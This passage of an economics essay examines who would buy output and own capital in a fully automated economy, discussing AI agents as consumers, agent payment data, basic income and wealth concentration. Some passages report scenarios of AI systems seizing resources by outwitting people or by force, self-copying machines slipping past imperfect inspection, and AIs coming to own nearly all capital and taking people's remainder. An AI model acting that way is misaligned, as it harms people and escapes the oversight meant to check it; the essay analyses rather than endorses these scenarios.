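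Drago and Laine note that rentier states sell to foreign buyers, and ask who powerful actors would produce for if most people had no money. They answer that owners and states would have their own goals, such as settling Mars or controlling territory, and that companies would trade with one another. This may be right, but it does not follow from the experience of oil exporters, whose customers included hundreds of millions of wage earners. That experience is evidence about how a government might treat people it does not need, but not about whether owners, firms and states would buy enough to replace wage earners' spending.

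## AI systems trading with one another

A fully automated world would have no foreign customers, but AI systems might become domestic ones. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) describes an idea he attributes to technology billionaires, in which AI agents would earn cryptocurrency by working for corporations and spend it on the energy, memory, network access and processing power they need for the work. Technology companies would then have trillions of AI customers instead of 9 billion human ones.

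Trade among AI systems would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a corporation pays an agent $10 for a task and the agent spends the $10 on computing. Firms as a group have paid out $10 and received $10, as they do with Kalecki's workers, who spend everything they earn. The corporation still needs a customer for whatever the agent helped it make.

### Following one purchase

An AI agent may do somebody's shopping. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as software that pursues goals "on behalf of principals", the people or organisations that set the task. If an agent orders a family's groceries, the family still pays for the food and eats it, so the purchase is ordinary final demand, which disappears if the family has no money.

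Automated firms owned by people may also buy from one another. A delivery company that runs on software buys batteries because it expects to sell deliveries, so its demand for batteries derives from demand for deliveries. The profit belongs to its human owners, who can spend it or reinvest it.

AI systems might one day hold wealth and spend it on aims of their own. If an AI bought a telescope to learn more about distant galaxies, without planning to sell the pictures, it would be a final buyer in the same sense as a person who buys a boat.

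Suppose a household pays an AI service $100 for tutoring. The service buys computing from a data centre, the data centre buys power, and the power firm uses some of the money to buy solar panels.

| Purchase | Price | Reason for buying | Counts towards aggregate demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household buys tutoring | $100 | To learn | $100, as consumption |
| AI service buys computing | $60 | To sell tutoring | $0 |
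| Data centre buys power | $20 | To sell computing | $0 |
| Power firm buys panels | $12 | To sell power for years | $12, as investment |

Sales add up to $192, but aggregate demand is only $112. The household is the final claimant on the tutoring. If the firms have no other costs, the owners of the AI service and the data centre each have a claim on $40, the power firm's owners on $20 and the panel maker's on $12. The panels count as final spending in the national accounts, but the power firm has no use for them unless somebody keeps buying power.

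An AI with its own money could replace the household without changing any of these figures. But if the AI service designed new panels for the panel maker, every purchase in the circle would help to make something else. Such a circle can keep going while it grows, as the compute and energy economy did. The firms' owners would be its only final claimants, and they would get nothing to consume until they took money out.

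### What agents buy now

Today's experiments all rely on people or companies for money or demand. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic put up the money, and its employees were the main customers. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. Later that year, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which 100 AI customers dealt with 300 AI businesses. The researchers decided in advance what the AI customers should want, and the customers often took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several.

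Payment systems for AI agents differ in how they identify the buyer. Under a protocol that Google announced in September 2025, users sign digital records of what an agent may buy, so each purchase can be traced to a person. Another system, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a payment in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. An intermediary then records the payment on a public blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

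In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these public records to check who was paying whom. They counted 136.7 million x402 payments made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain they studied. The payments totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents each. They grouped digital wallets that shared a source of money or had other signs of a link, and sorted the payments by where the money went.

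| Recipient | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The payer itself, or a closed loop of linked wallets | 21% | $23.9 million |
| Another wallet in the payer's group | 64% | $7.4 million |
| Somebody outside any group linked to the payer | 15% | $12.8 million |

One operator, lnpay, ran 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to its own hub. The hub later sent 98% of its $416,000 in receipts back to the wallets' original funder. Three other wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025. Circular payments like these cost an operator almost nothing because the intermediary covers the fees, and a high payment count makes a system look popular.

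Only about $188,000 can be shown to have gone from apparently independent payers to services in x402's public catalogue. Genuine demand could be as high as $20.3 million if every payment that was not provably fake came from a real customer, but even that is only about $72,000 a day. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they belonged to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

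Chains like the one from tutoring to solar panels rarely appear in the data. Money flows from many payers to a few hubs and rarely on to another seller. But sellers may pay their suppliers in other ways. Agents that use ordinary bank cards also leave no public record, so total agent purchases could be much larger than the data show. The x402 records also don't show whether an AI was involved. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer. So far, the data give no sign that AI systems are a new source of final demand.

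### Can a machine be a final buyer?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 post that economics courses make people worse at thinking about future AI systems that could found companies, do research and operate robots on their own. He expected the number of these systems to grow explosively, because additional systems would find new things to do, as additional people always have, and each one would become cheaper as more were made.

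The commenter jmh objected that, under Say's law, extra demand has to come from extra production of something else, and asked where it would come from in this case. Byrnes answered that demand and production both grow when a human population grows, and that the same explanation applies when the number of AIs grows.

Byrnes's analogy leaves out who gets paid. Immigrants can buy things because they keep their wages. An AI that somebody owns earns money for its owner, so whether its earnings add to demand depends on what the owner does with them.

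Another commenter, David Stinson, said that people can consume things for their own sake, not just to make more money later, and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes asked him to imagine AIs that wanted films and cars, and then AIs that wanted to complete ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or, if their goals had gone badly wrong, building paperclip factories the size of a galaxy. Some people already spend their money on ambitious projects. Jeff Bezos dreamed of rockets as a child and, according to Byrnes, now puts $2 billion a year into his rocket company, Blue Origin. The economy would not collapse if everybody bought rockets instead of films.

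Stinson replied that whether a purchase is final consumption depends on the buyer's intention, whatever the product. Bezos can spend his own money on rockets without expecting a profit. But if every big company announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to write down what they had expected to earn, causing a collapse. An AI's spending would be separate from its owners' only if its preferences had nothing to do with theirs, and Stinson wanted an argument that this would happen.

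Byrnes thought this was just accounting. Food for slaves presumably counted as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If a different legal arrangement replaced slavery but had the same practical effect, the food would count as consumption, and GDP would jump although nothing real had changed.

Byrnes is right that a final buyer need not be human, and Stinson's test of intention allows for this. The distinction between final and intermediate buyers matters beyond accounting, because a firm that buys computing in order to sell tutoring will stop when the tutoring stops selling, while a buyer who wants the computing for its own sake can continue until the money runs out. Some of Byrnes's examples also involve human demand. An AI that looks for a cancer cure because its programmers told it to is pursuing their aim, probably with their money.

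In the running example, AI systems could fill the whole gap in demand if they owned enough capital. Suppose they received 55 of the 95 in profits and spent it all on telescopes, while human owners received 40, consumed 15 and invested 25. Firms would sell their full output of 100, with AI systems supplying the demand that Malthus expected from landlords.

### Machines that absorb resources

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats consumption by people and investment in machines alike. People and machines both absorb spending to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and both supply work, so

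spending that people absorb + spending that machines absorb = output

Korinek says in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business) that electricity serves the same basic economic function for machines as food does for people.

Output in this model also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Machines with low productivity compete with people for it. More productive machines add more than they use, so an economy with some machines can support more people than one with none. An economy with machines and no people is also possible.

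The number of people and machines depends on who controls resources. AI systems might start out with property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also take resources by outwitting people or using force. One of Korinek's examples is a computer virus, which uses up resources without needing to be conscious.

The model shows that a machine economy could function, but not why anyone would direct output to the machines. It also counts a machine's upkeep as spending in its own right, which removes the difference between derived and final demand. Korinek describes firms such as Google and Facebook as today's most tangible artificial agents, and cites the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. But those companies built them to make money from advertising and other services, and the profit belonged to their shareholders.

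*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models an AI entity that owns all the capital and has its own goals. The more patient the entity is, the smaller the share of its resources it spends on those goals each year. If it values spending next year at 96% of the same spending this year, it spends 4% of its resources each year. For example, if capital of 100 turns into 125 over a year, the entity spends 5 and has 120 left. A 4% tax on that 120 would raise 4.8 for people to consume, and capital would still grow from 100 to 115.2.

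If people are equally patient, 4% is also the best tax rate for them in the basic version of the model. A higher rate would give them more now but slow the growth of the capital being taxed. The best rate depends heavily on people's preferences, and in another example it is about 11%.

The AI's own goals and human consumption together take 9.8 of the 125, or about 8%. The entity reinvests everything else, so the model rules out unsold goods by assumption. It also assumes that a government could tax an entity that owned the whole economy, which seems optimistic.

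Korinek and Lockwood say the entity could stand for a machine with desires, an AI industry whose few human owners already consume nearly all they want, or AI that a government or non-profit runs for the public's benefit. The economy could therefore look much the same whether or not the law let machines own anything.

### Firms without people

AI systems could own property only if the law recognised them as legal persons. They would need the right to hold assets and sign contracts in their own name, and courts would need the power to make them pay compensation. At present, an AI system is somebody's property, and its earnings belong to whoever owns or operates it. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat it as an open question what institutions markets with AI agents would need.

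A legal person need not be human. A company is one, though people normally own and run it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already makes it possible for a program to run a company that nobody owns. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Courts might not accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Wyoming lets an algorithm manage certain companies, but they still have members.

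A foundation might be simpler, because it has no shareholders and spends its money on the purpose its founder chose. If its trustees always followed an AI's advice, the AI would in effect control the money. An ordinary company could come close to this if an AI made all its decisions and reinvested all its profits, and its shareholders never objected. People would own the company but get no dividends, although they could still vote to change this.

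Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) takes the idea to its extreme. It starts with a company that makes electric car batteries. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother drives one of the cars to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving any human purpose.

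In Alexander's simplest example, one company uses steel to make mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two companies could supply each other, much as the compute and energy firms do.

Alexander doubts that such loops would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies could sell to earlier ones, so all demand should trace back to something a person wants. People should likewise be the "stockholders of last resort", because the money in an automated fund originally came from a person. If a philanthropist created an automated charity for mathematical research and it held 0.1% of the money, only about 0.1% of the economy would serve mathematics.

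This explains well how companies start, but a company can change customers later. A battery maker that began by serving drivers could survive the loss of those customers by selling to mines. Alexander also worries that if a hundred layers of companies stood between people and a mine, and each served the next slightly badly, the mine might end up doing something nobody wanted.

His example of an accidental loop is a pair of pricing programs that raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. It shows that programs can drive up a price together, but not that they can provide a buyer.

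Graeme, the first reader to comment, objected that consumers are harder to replace than managers or investors. Even if AI made nearly everybody obsolete, a few million very rich people would still own the first AIs and have a claim on the output. But if these owners let automated funds reinvest it all, the economy would look a lot like the one Alexander describes. Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would disrupt the world first.

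### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how machines could crowd out human consumption without owning or wanting anything. In the model, people own the firms and the electricity supply. Each machine builds new machines before it switches to consumer goods. Its software determines how many it builds, and each new machine gets a copy of that software.

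To illustrate this, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, machines last for one period, and output is 400 × machines/(machines + 100).

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each of which makes one replacement and one unit of consumer goods. If a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 machines on average, its descendants increase by 1% a generation while the other machines only replace themselves. At that rate, it would have about 145 descendants after 500 generations.

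If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, the market can prevent machines from copying themselves too much. Machines that do so sell for nothing, so firms give them less electricity and they die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the ones that copy themselves too much spread until there are 300 machines and people have nothing to consume.

Even very good inspection leads to the same result if it is imperfect. Suppose inspectors measure how many copies each machine makes, with errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, and buyers reject the copies if the reading is above 1.1. If large errors are rare, as in a triangular distribution, inspectors catch a machine that makes 1.01 copies only once in 200 times, so its descendants still increase by about 0.5% a generation. Better inspection would stop this machine, but one that deviated even less would still get through.

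This depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, inspectors would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its descendants would die out. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that errors become gradually rarer as they approach 0.1.

The model also leaves out any collective response. Firms react only to prices, even as consumption falls to zero, although people could unplug the machines at any time. A government could presumably notice that consumer goods were disappearing and cut off the electricity. Once the copiers have taken over, machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so owners earn nothing from this economy and pay nothing to run it. Anyone who had to pay for electricity would have a good reason to switch the machines off.

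## Whether owners gain by giving people money to spend

If owners have no other customers, they could create some by giving everyone else money. In his appeal to the leaders of AI companies, Reich assumes that they would gain by doing this. The usual precedent is Henry Ford, who in the popular account doubled his workers' pay so they could buy his cars.

### The five-dollar day

In January 1914, Ford Motor Company raised its minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5 and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports that the company expected this to cost $10 million in the first year, about half its forecast profit.

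Sales to workers could not have covered the cost of the raise. Ford had about 14,000 workers and made 248,307 cars in 1913. If every worker had bought a new car every year, those purchases would have made up less than 6% of output. At the 1914 price of $550, workers would have paid Ford $7.7 million a year, which is less than the raise cost, even before subtracting the expense of making the cars. At Ford's usual profit of 31% of sales, the company would have made about $2.4 million on those cars.

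The scheme's rules don't fit the popular account either. The company excluded women and most unmarried men under 22, and 150 inspectors visited workers' homes to check how they lived. Workers could lose the extra pay for drinking too much or showing too little interest in a savings account. The company probably wouldn't have insisted that workers save if it had mainly wanted them as customers.

Raff and Summers think Ford's raise mostly bought better work. In 1913 the company hired 50,448 men to keep about 13,600 jobs filled, a turnover rate of 370%, and a tenth of the workforce was absent on a typical day. Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, and absence fell to 2.5%. They estimate that savings on training covered only about 6% of the raise, so most of the benefit had to come from effort. One foreman remembered that "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Ford made 15%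 more cars a day with 14% fewer workers, and its profit rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Ford had begun installing moving assembly lines in 1913, and a recession around Detroit made people less willing to quit. Raff later changed his mind about the motive. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he finds it implausible that Ford raised pay to increase output, and argues that the company shared its profits because workers might otherwise have acted together against it. On either explanation, Ford paid people whose cooperation it needed on the factory floor, and owners of fully automated factories would not need that cooperation.

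### Getting the money back

When factories are already busy, owners as a group lose by giving people money to spend. If they give away $100 and people spend all of it on what the owners' firms make, the owners get their $100 back but give up $100 worth of goods they could have had themselves.

The gift costs owners much less if the factories would otherwise stand idle. In the running example, output falls to 42 when wages collapse and owners go on spending 40. The table compares this case with two gifts and with an economy in which owners buy everything themselves.

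| | No gift, factories idle | Gift of 55 | Gift of 45, owners invest 8 more | No gift, owners fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone else's income | 2 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Owners' profits after the gift | 40 | 40 | 50 | 95 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 15 | 17 | 26 |
| Investment | 25 | 25 | 33 | 69 |

A gift of 55 from owners restores everyone else's income to 60, but owners gain nothing because they earn 55 more and give 55 away. Idle capacity therefore makes giving nearly free, but not profitable. If running the idle machines used up fuel and parts worth a tenth of the extra output, owners would be worse off by about 6.

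Owners come out ahead only if they respond to busier factories by investing more. In the third column they invest an extra 8, which raises their profits by 10, as in the earlier example of Kalecki's equation. After paying for fuel and wear, they gain about 4. They could have earned the same profits by investing the extra 8 without giving anyone money, but with more than half their capacity idle, they would have had little reason to invest.

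This is a reasonable argument for a gift during a slump, but it is much weaker once owners have found other things to buy. In the last column, owners already receive 95, so a gift of 55 would leave them 55 worse off.

### Cheaper products for owners

Mass sales might also help owners by lowering the price of things they want. In the earlier car example, each owner would pay $220,000 if the 10,000 owners were the only buyers, but $22,000 if there were a million buyers. It may seem that owners would gain by giving 990,000 other people the money to buy a car.

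Owners would not gain by giving people money to spend. If only owners buy cars, they spend $2.2 billion. If they pay for everybody's car, the price of each car falls by 90%, but their total spending rises to $22 billion.

The scheme can work if the other buyers have money of their own. Suppose each of them has $21,000 and needs another $1,000. Owners then spend $0.99 billion on gifts and $0.22 billion on their own cars, a total of $1.21 billion, which saves them $0.99 billion. They save because each of the other buyers contributes $1,000 more than the $20,000 it costs to build a car, which helps pay for development. People with no income could not contribute anything.

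Some products improve when more people use them, whoever pays. If a drug has a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, a group of 10,000 users has an 18% chance of including at least one case, while a million users would have about 20. Owners might well gain by paying for other people's medicine, because wider use would reveal such side effects, but they could do this without giving people a general income.

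### Why one firm would not pay

Even a gift that benefits owners as a group loses money for any one of them that gives alone. In the third column of the table, firms give away 45 and their combined profits, before subtracting the gift, rise by 55, so each dollar brings back about $1.22. But a firm with a hundredth of the economy's sales would get back only about 1.2 cents for each dollar it gave, so it would do better to keep its money and let other firms pay.

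Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove a version of this for profit-sharing. If a firm in their model gives its workers part of its profits, the workers spend a fraction λ of the money in the sector, and the firm receives only one Nth of that spending. It therefore recovers

λ/N of each dollar it shares

With λ at 0.5 and ten firms, that is 5 cents. Sharing nothing is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

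If all ten firms shared their profits, they would together recover 50 cents of each dollar, because workers would spend the other half in other industries. For a whole economy, λ could be close to 1, in which case owners would roughly break even, as they do with the gift of 55.

A tax would stop individual firms from leaving the cost to others. An owner who refuses to give money away might therefore still support a basic income that every firm had to help pay for, depending on what the owner's firm sells.

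### Necessities and luxuries

Suppose the government pays for the gift of 55 by taxing all profits at the same rate. The after-tax profits of firms that make goods for workers would rise from 2 to 24, while those of all other firms would fall from 38 to 16. These are the profits each group earned before automation. Owners of supermarkets and car plants would gain 22 at the expense of other owners, and somebody with shares in every industry would neither gain nor lose.

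*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a conflict of this kind. People buy goods in a fixed order, one unit of each, until their money runs out. Each good's modern production method has a single owner, who cannot charge more than it would cost to make the good by an older method that anyone may use. AI replaces the skilled staff that the owners' firms once needed, so the middle class disappears. Everyone then earns the same wage for unskilled work and receives a basic income, which the government funds by taxing profits.

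In this example, the wage is 10, and each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. All figures in the table are per person.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each person buys | Profit per good after tax | Total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 33% | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 75% | 6 | 16 | 0.125 | 2 |

The maker of the fifth good sells to everybody at any of these tax rates, so it wants no tax. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing without a basic income, so it prefers a tax of 33%, which is just enough to make its product affordable. The maker of the sixteenth good does best at 75%. A luxury in this model is therefore anything just beyond what wages can buy, which can be something as ordinary as a dishwasher.

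Owners as a group lose money by funding a basic income. A basic income of 2 raises their profits before tax by only 1, because the extra goods cost something to make.

The outcome depends on how owners influence the government. If one luxury maker decides policy, it chooses a basic income large enough for people to afford its product. If the government cannot collect enough tax to fund that income, the luxury maker may prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers keep their jobs and can still buy the product. Saint-Paul calls this "post-Fordism".

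If owners instead compete by offering money to policymakers, the policy with the highest total profit wins. Makers of necessities outbid everyone else, and there is no basic income. But if they expect popular pressure to force heavy redistribution once AI arrives, they try to block AI. Saint-Paul also considers owners who value staying in business for its own sake. Luxury makers would then bid more to block AI, because it would put many of them out of business.

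These results are weak evidence about an economy without wages. If the unskilled wage were zero, Saint-Paul's formulas would give a basic income of zero at any tax rate below 100%, because mass producers would have no profits to tax. He assumes that owners are too few for their own purchases to support mass production. Everyone in the model has work, so there is no slump for the basic income to end. The model is better evidence that owners would disagree about a basic income than that they would pay for it.

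### Profits that owners turned down

Owners have sometimes opposed spending that would have raised their profits. According to Kalecki's *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, big business fought government job-creation programmes in the United States and France during the Great Depression. Kalecki was considering spending funded by government borrowing, which adds to profits without taxing anyone, so owners would gain more from it than from a basic income they funded themselves.

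Kalecki thought business leaders had several reasons to oppose government spending to maintain full employment. Governments normally avoid upsetting business because a loss of business confidence causes unemployment. A government that could create jobs itself would have less to fear. Subsidizing consumption also offended the belief that people should earn their living, and he found that business leaders resisted it even more than public works. Above all, workers who did not fear dismissal would be harder to control. He concluded that business leaders valued "discipline in the factories" and "political stability" more than profits.

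Kalecki offers little direct evidence about these motives. His argument about discipline would also be much weaker under full automation, because there would be hardly any staff to discipline. Owners could still worry about losing influence over governments, since those who controlled nearly all investment could still threaten to withhold it.

### Paying for other reasons

Owners may support a basic income even if they don't need the sales it would bring. They might fear unrest, as the rulers of some oil states have and as Ford did, according to Raff's later account. Voters might impose the payments whether or not owners liked them. Some owners would want to help, and others would enjoy the praise. Ford's announcement got more than fifty columns in the New York press within a week.

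None of these reasons requires people to spend money. An owner who feared riots or cared about hungry families could give away food, housing and medicine straight from automated factories, though this would bring in no revenue. Fear and kindness could therefore keep people supplied even if firms had plenty of other customers, whereas owners who supported people only to make sales would have no reason to continue once other buyers took the output.

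How much owners gave people would also depend on why they gave it. In the running example, owners would have to hand over 55 of every 100 units of output to replace the lost demand. Keeping people alive would cost far less, because bare subsistence costs little more than 1% of income in a country as rich as the United States. Owners who wanted only to prevent starvation could stop there, but other buyers would still have to buy nearly everything the economy produced.

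## Who would come to own an automated economy

Owners who consume little and give little away have more left to invest, so over time they come to own more of the economy. Today people who start with nothing can build wealth by saving from their wages. A household with $100,000 in savings, a 5% return and a wage of $60,000 can spend $62,000 a year and still save $3,000. If it loses the wage and keeps spending as before, its savings run out in less than two years. Without wages, a family's wealth depends on what it starts with, the return it earns, how much it consumes and what others give it.

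### How a share grows or shrinks

Suppose a group earns a return r on its wealth and consumes a fraction c of that wealth (not of its income) each year, while the total wealth of the economy grows at a rate g. The group's own wealth grows at r − c, so

growth rate of the group's share = (r − c) − g

A group's share of total wealth stays the same if c, the fraction of its wealth it consumes each year, equals r − g, its rate of return minus the growth rate of total wealth. A group that earns 10% while total wealth grows by 8% can consume 2% of its wealth a year and keep the same share. If it earns only 7%, its share falls even if it consumes nothing.

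If everyone earns the same return, a group keeps its share of total wealth by consuming the same fraction of its wealth as the average owner. Anyone who consumes a smaller fraction increases their share, which reduces the combined share of everyone else.

Consumption shrinks a group's share fastest when the economy grows as fast as it can. The compute and energy economy reaches its top growth rate of 25% only if its owners reinvest everything, and 25% is also the return they earn. With r equal to g, the formula becomes −c, so a group that consumes anything loses share. A group that consumes 2% of its wealth a year loses half its share in about 35 years, and one that consumes 10% loses half in about 7.

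Those figures apply to a group too small to affect total growth. People as a whole currently own nearly everything, so their consumption would slow the growth of total wealth, and their share would fall more gradually at first. The right-hand column below shows the case where people start with 90% of all wealth and the owners of the other 10% earn the same return and consume nothing.

| Wealth consumed each year | Small group: years until its share halves | People who own 90%: years until they own half |
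|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 110 |
| 5% | 14 | 44 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |

The owners who consume nothing might be AI systems that own property, or foundations that never spend their money. Without such owners, people would keep all the wealth no matter how much they consumed, and the formula would only determine which people held it.

A group can lose most of its share of wealth and still become much richer. If wealth earns 25% a year and its owners consume 2% of it, their share halves in 35 years, but their consumption grows roughly 3,000-fold. The smaller share matters more for things in fixed supply, such as land, because richer bidders can push up the price. A smaller share may also mean less political influence.

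### Piketty's argument without workers

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes more concentrated from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. The rich save more, and they earn higher returns because they can pay for better managers and have access to more kinds of investment.

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. When the rich accumulated capital in the past, its return fell and wages rose, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. Under full automation, new machines would not need workers, so returns could stay high as machines multiplied, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

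Income would then be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95 even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure they know of is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

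The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to do badly. An ordinary house in Kansas City can't be used to make robots, and the very rich will not want to live in it. Much of its value comes from being near other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted to work.

Small savers may also earn lower returns, because the public cannot easily buy shares in the fastest-growing companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel think this share rose largely because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess.

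This barrier has since weakened. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that ordinary Americans could soon own some of Anthropic through index funds and retirement accounts.

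But by the time small savers could buy shares in Anthropic's IPO, most of the growth in its value had gone to its founders, staff and private investors. The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). It set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Those shares were worth at most about $16 billion at the offer price, or roughly 1% of the company.

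In the past, large fortunes often broke up because heirs spent them or new entrepreneurs overtook them. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less. If AI systems start the new companies, whoever owns those systems gets the profits. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly. A family that did spend its capital could never earn it back by working.

Investors who save a lot can still lose their wealth by taking too much risk. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of gaining 60% or losing 50%. Its average return is 5%, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $80, so somebody who keeps everything in it will almost certainly be ruined eventually. The Kelly rule is to invest the share of one's wealth that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is about a sixth each year, with the rest in cash. Trammell and Patel expect patient investors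 who roughly follow this rule to end up with nearly everything.

### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one. Suppose a rich owner earns 10% a year on their wealth and consumes 1% of it, while a small saver earns 8% and consumes 5%. The owner's wealth grows by 9% a year and the saver's by 3%. To stop the owner's wealth from growing faster than the saver's, the government would have to take about 6% of it every year, or somewhat less if it gave the money to small savers and they invested part of it.

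They would also tax large inheritances and top up small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will consume themselves, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. Taxing land and natural resources would not discourage saving, but these account for only about 5% of income.

The main practical difficulty is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A tax haven that attracted fast-growing robot factories might also soon become too powerful for other countries to threaten.

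In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. The tax would raise the incomes of people without capital, but ownership of capital would still become more concentrated.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. If people remained useful for anything, capital would have to grow without limit to push their share that low. For that growth to continue, the return on new machines would always have to cover depreciation and reward saving, however many machines already existed. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year as better models appear. If savers also want 3% a year, each new machine must return at least 33% a year. Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead rise to 70% or 80% and stop there.

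This is a good objection to the claim about 100%, but an 80% share would already give owners most of the income. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double in about a year while also replacing worn-out equipment, which suggests that returns could stay above this threshold for quite a while.

Albrecht also objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers. Suppose the first machine in an economy adds 12 to yearly output, the second 11, the third 10 and so on. Savers build machines as long as each one earns them at least 4 after tax. Every machine earns what the last one built adds to output, and workers receive the rest.

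| | No tax | Half of returns taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines built | 9 | 5 |
| Output | 72 | 50 |
| Owners' income after tax | 36 | 20 |
| Wages | 36 | 10 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 20 |

Owners earn 4 per machine with or without the tax, because they build fewer machines when taxed. Workers end up with 30 instead of 36, even if they receive all the tax revenue. Albrecht argues that the loss to workers is larger when machines can copy themselves and move easily, because owners can then respond more strongly to a tax.

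But under full automation there are no wages to lose. If each machine added 12 no matter how many there were, owners would still earn 6 after the tax, more than the 4 they require. They would keep building machines, though probably more slowly, and people without capital would receive 6 per machine instead of nothing. Albrecht's objection is therefore a good reason for caution while most people live on wages, but it is much weaker for the economy that Trammell and Patel describe.

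### Whether property claims would last

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions. But he rejects the assumptions that people will remain the main owners of capital, that people can invest sensibly among AI systems far cleverer than they are, and that someone will enforce people's property claims forever, even claims to whole galaxies.

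History gives some reason to doubt that property rights would be respected. French savers bought large amounts of Russian government bonds before the First World War and lost their money when the Bolsheviks repudiated the debt in 1918. Full automation would be a bigger change than most revolutions. Mowshowitz also notes that the heavy wealth tax Trammell and Patel want would itself be a mild failure to respect property rights.

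He expects that if the law let AI systems own property, they would end up with nearly all the capital because they would be the best investors. The AI systems might then take what people had left while respecting one another's claims. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay adds that new kinds of capital could appear too quickly for people to know what to buy. People would then have a lower r in the formula as well as a higher c.

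Mowshowitz does not much mind unequal wealth in itself. He sees no problem with one person having a comfortable life and another having the Andromeda galaxy, as long as the first can enjoy that life in peace. In such a rich economy, a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. The arithmetic seems right, but somebody has to make the owners pay. The tax has the same weakness as the property claims, because both depend on a government that powerful owners obey.

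### Shares without votes

Owning part of a company normally means having a claim on its profits. Controlling it means deciding what it builds, whom it sells to and how much it pays out. Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, separates the two almost completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the main classes of shares:

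| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
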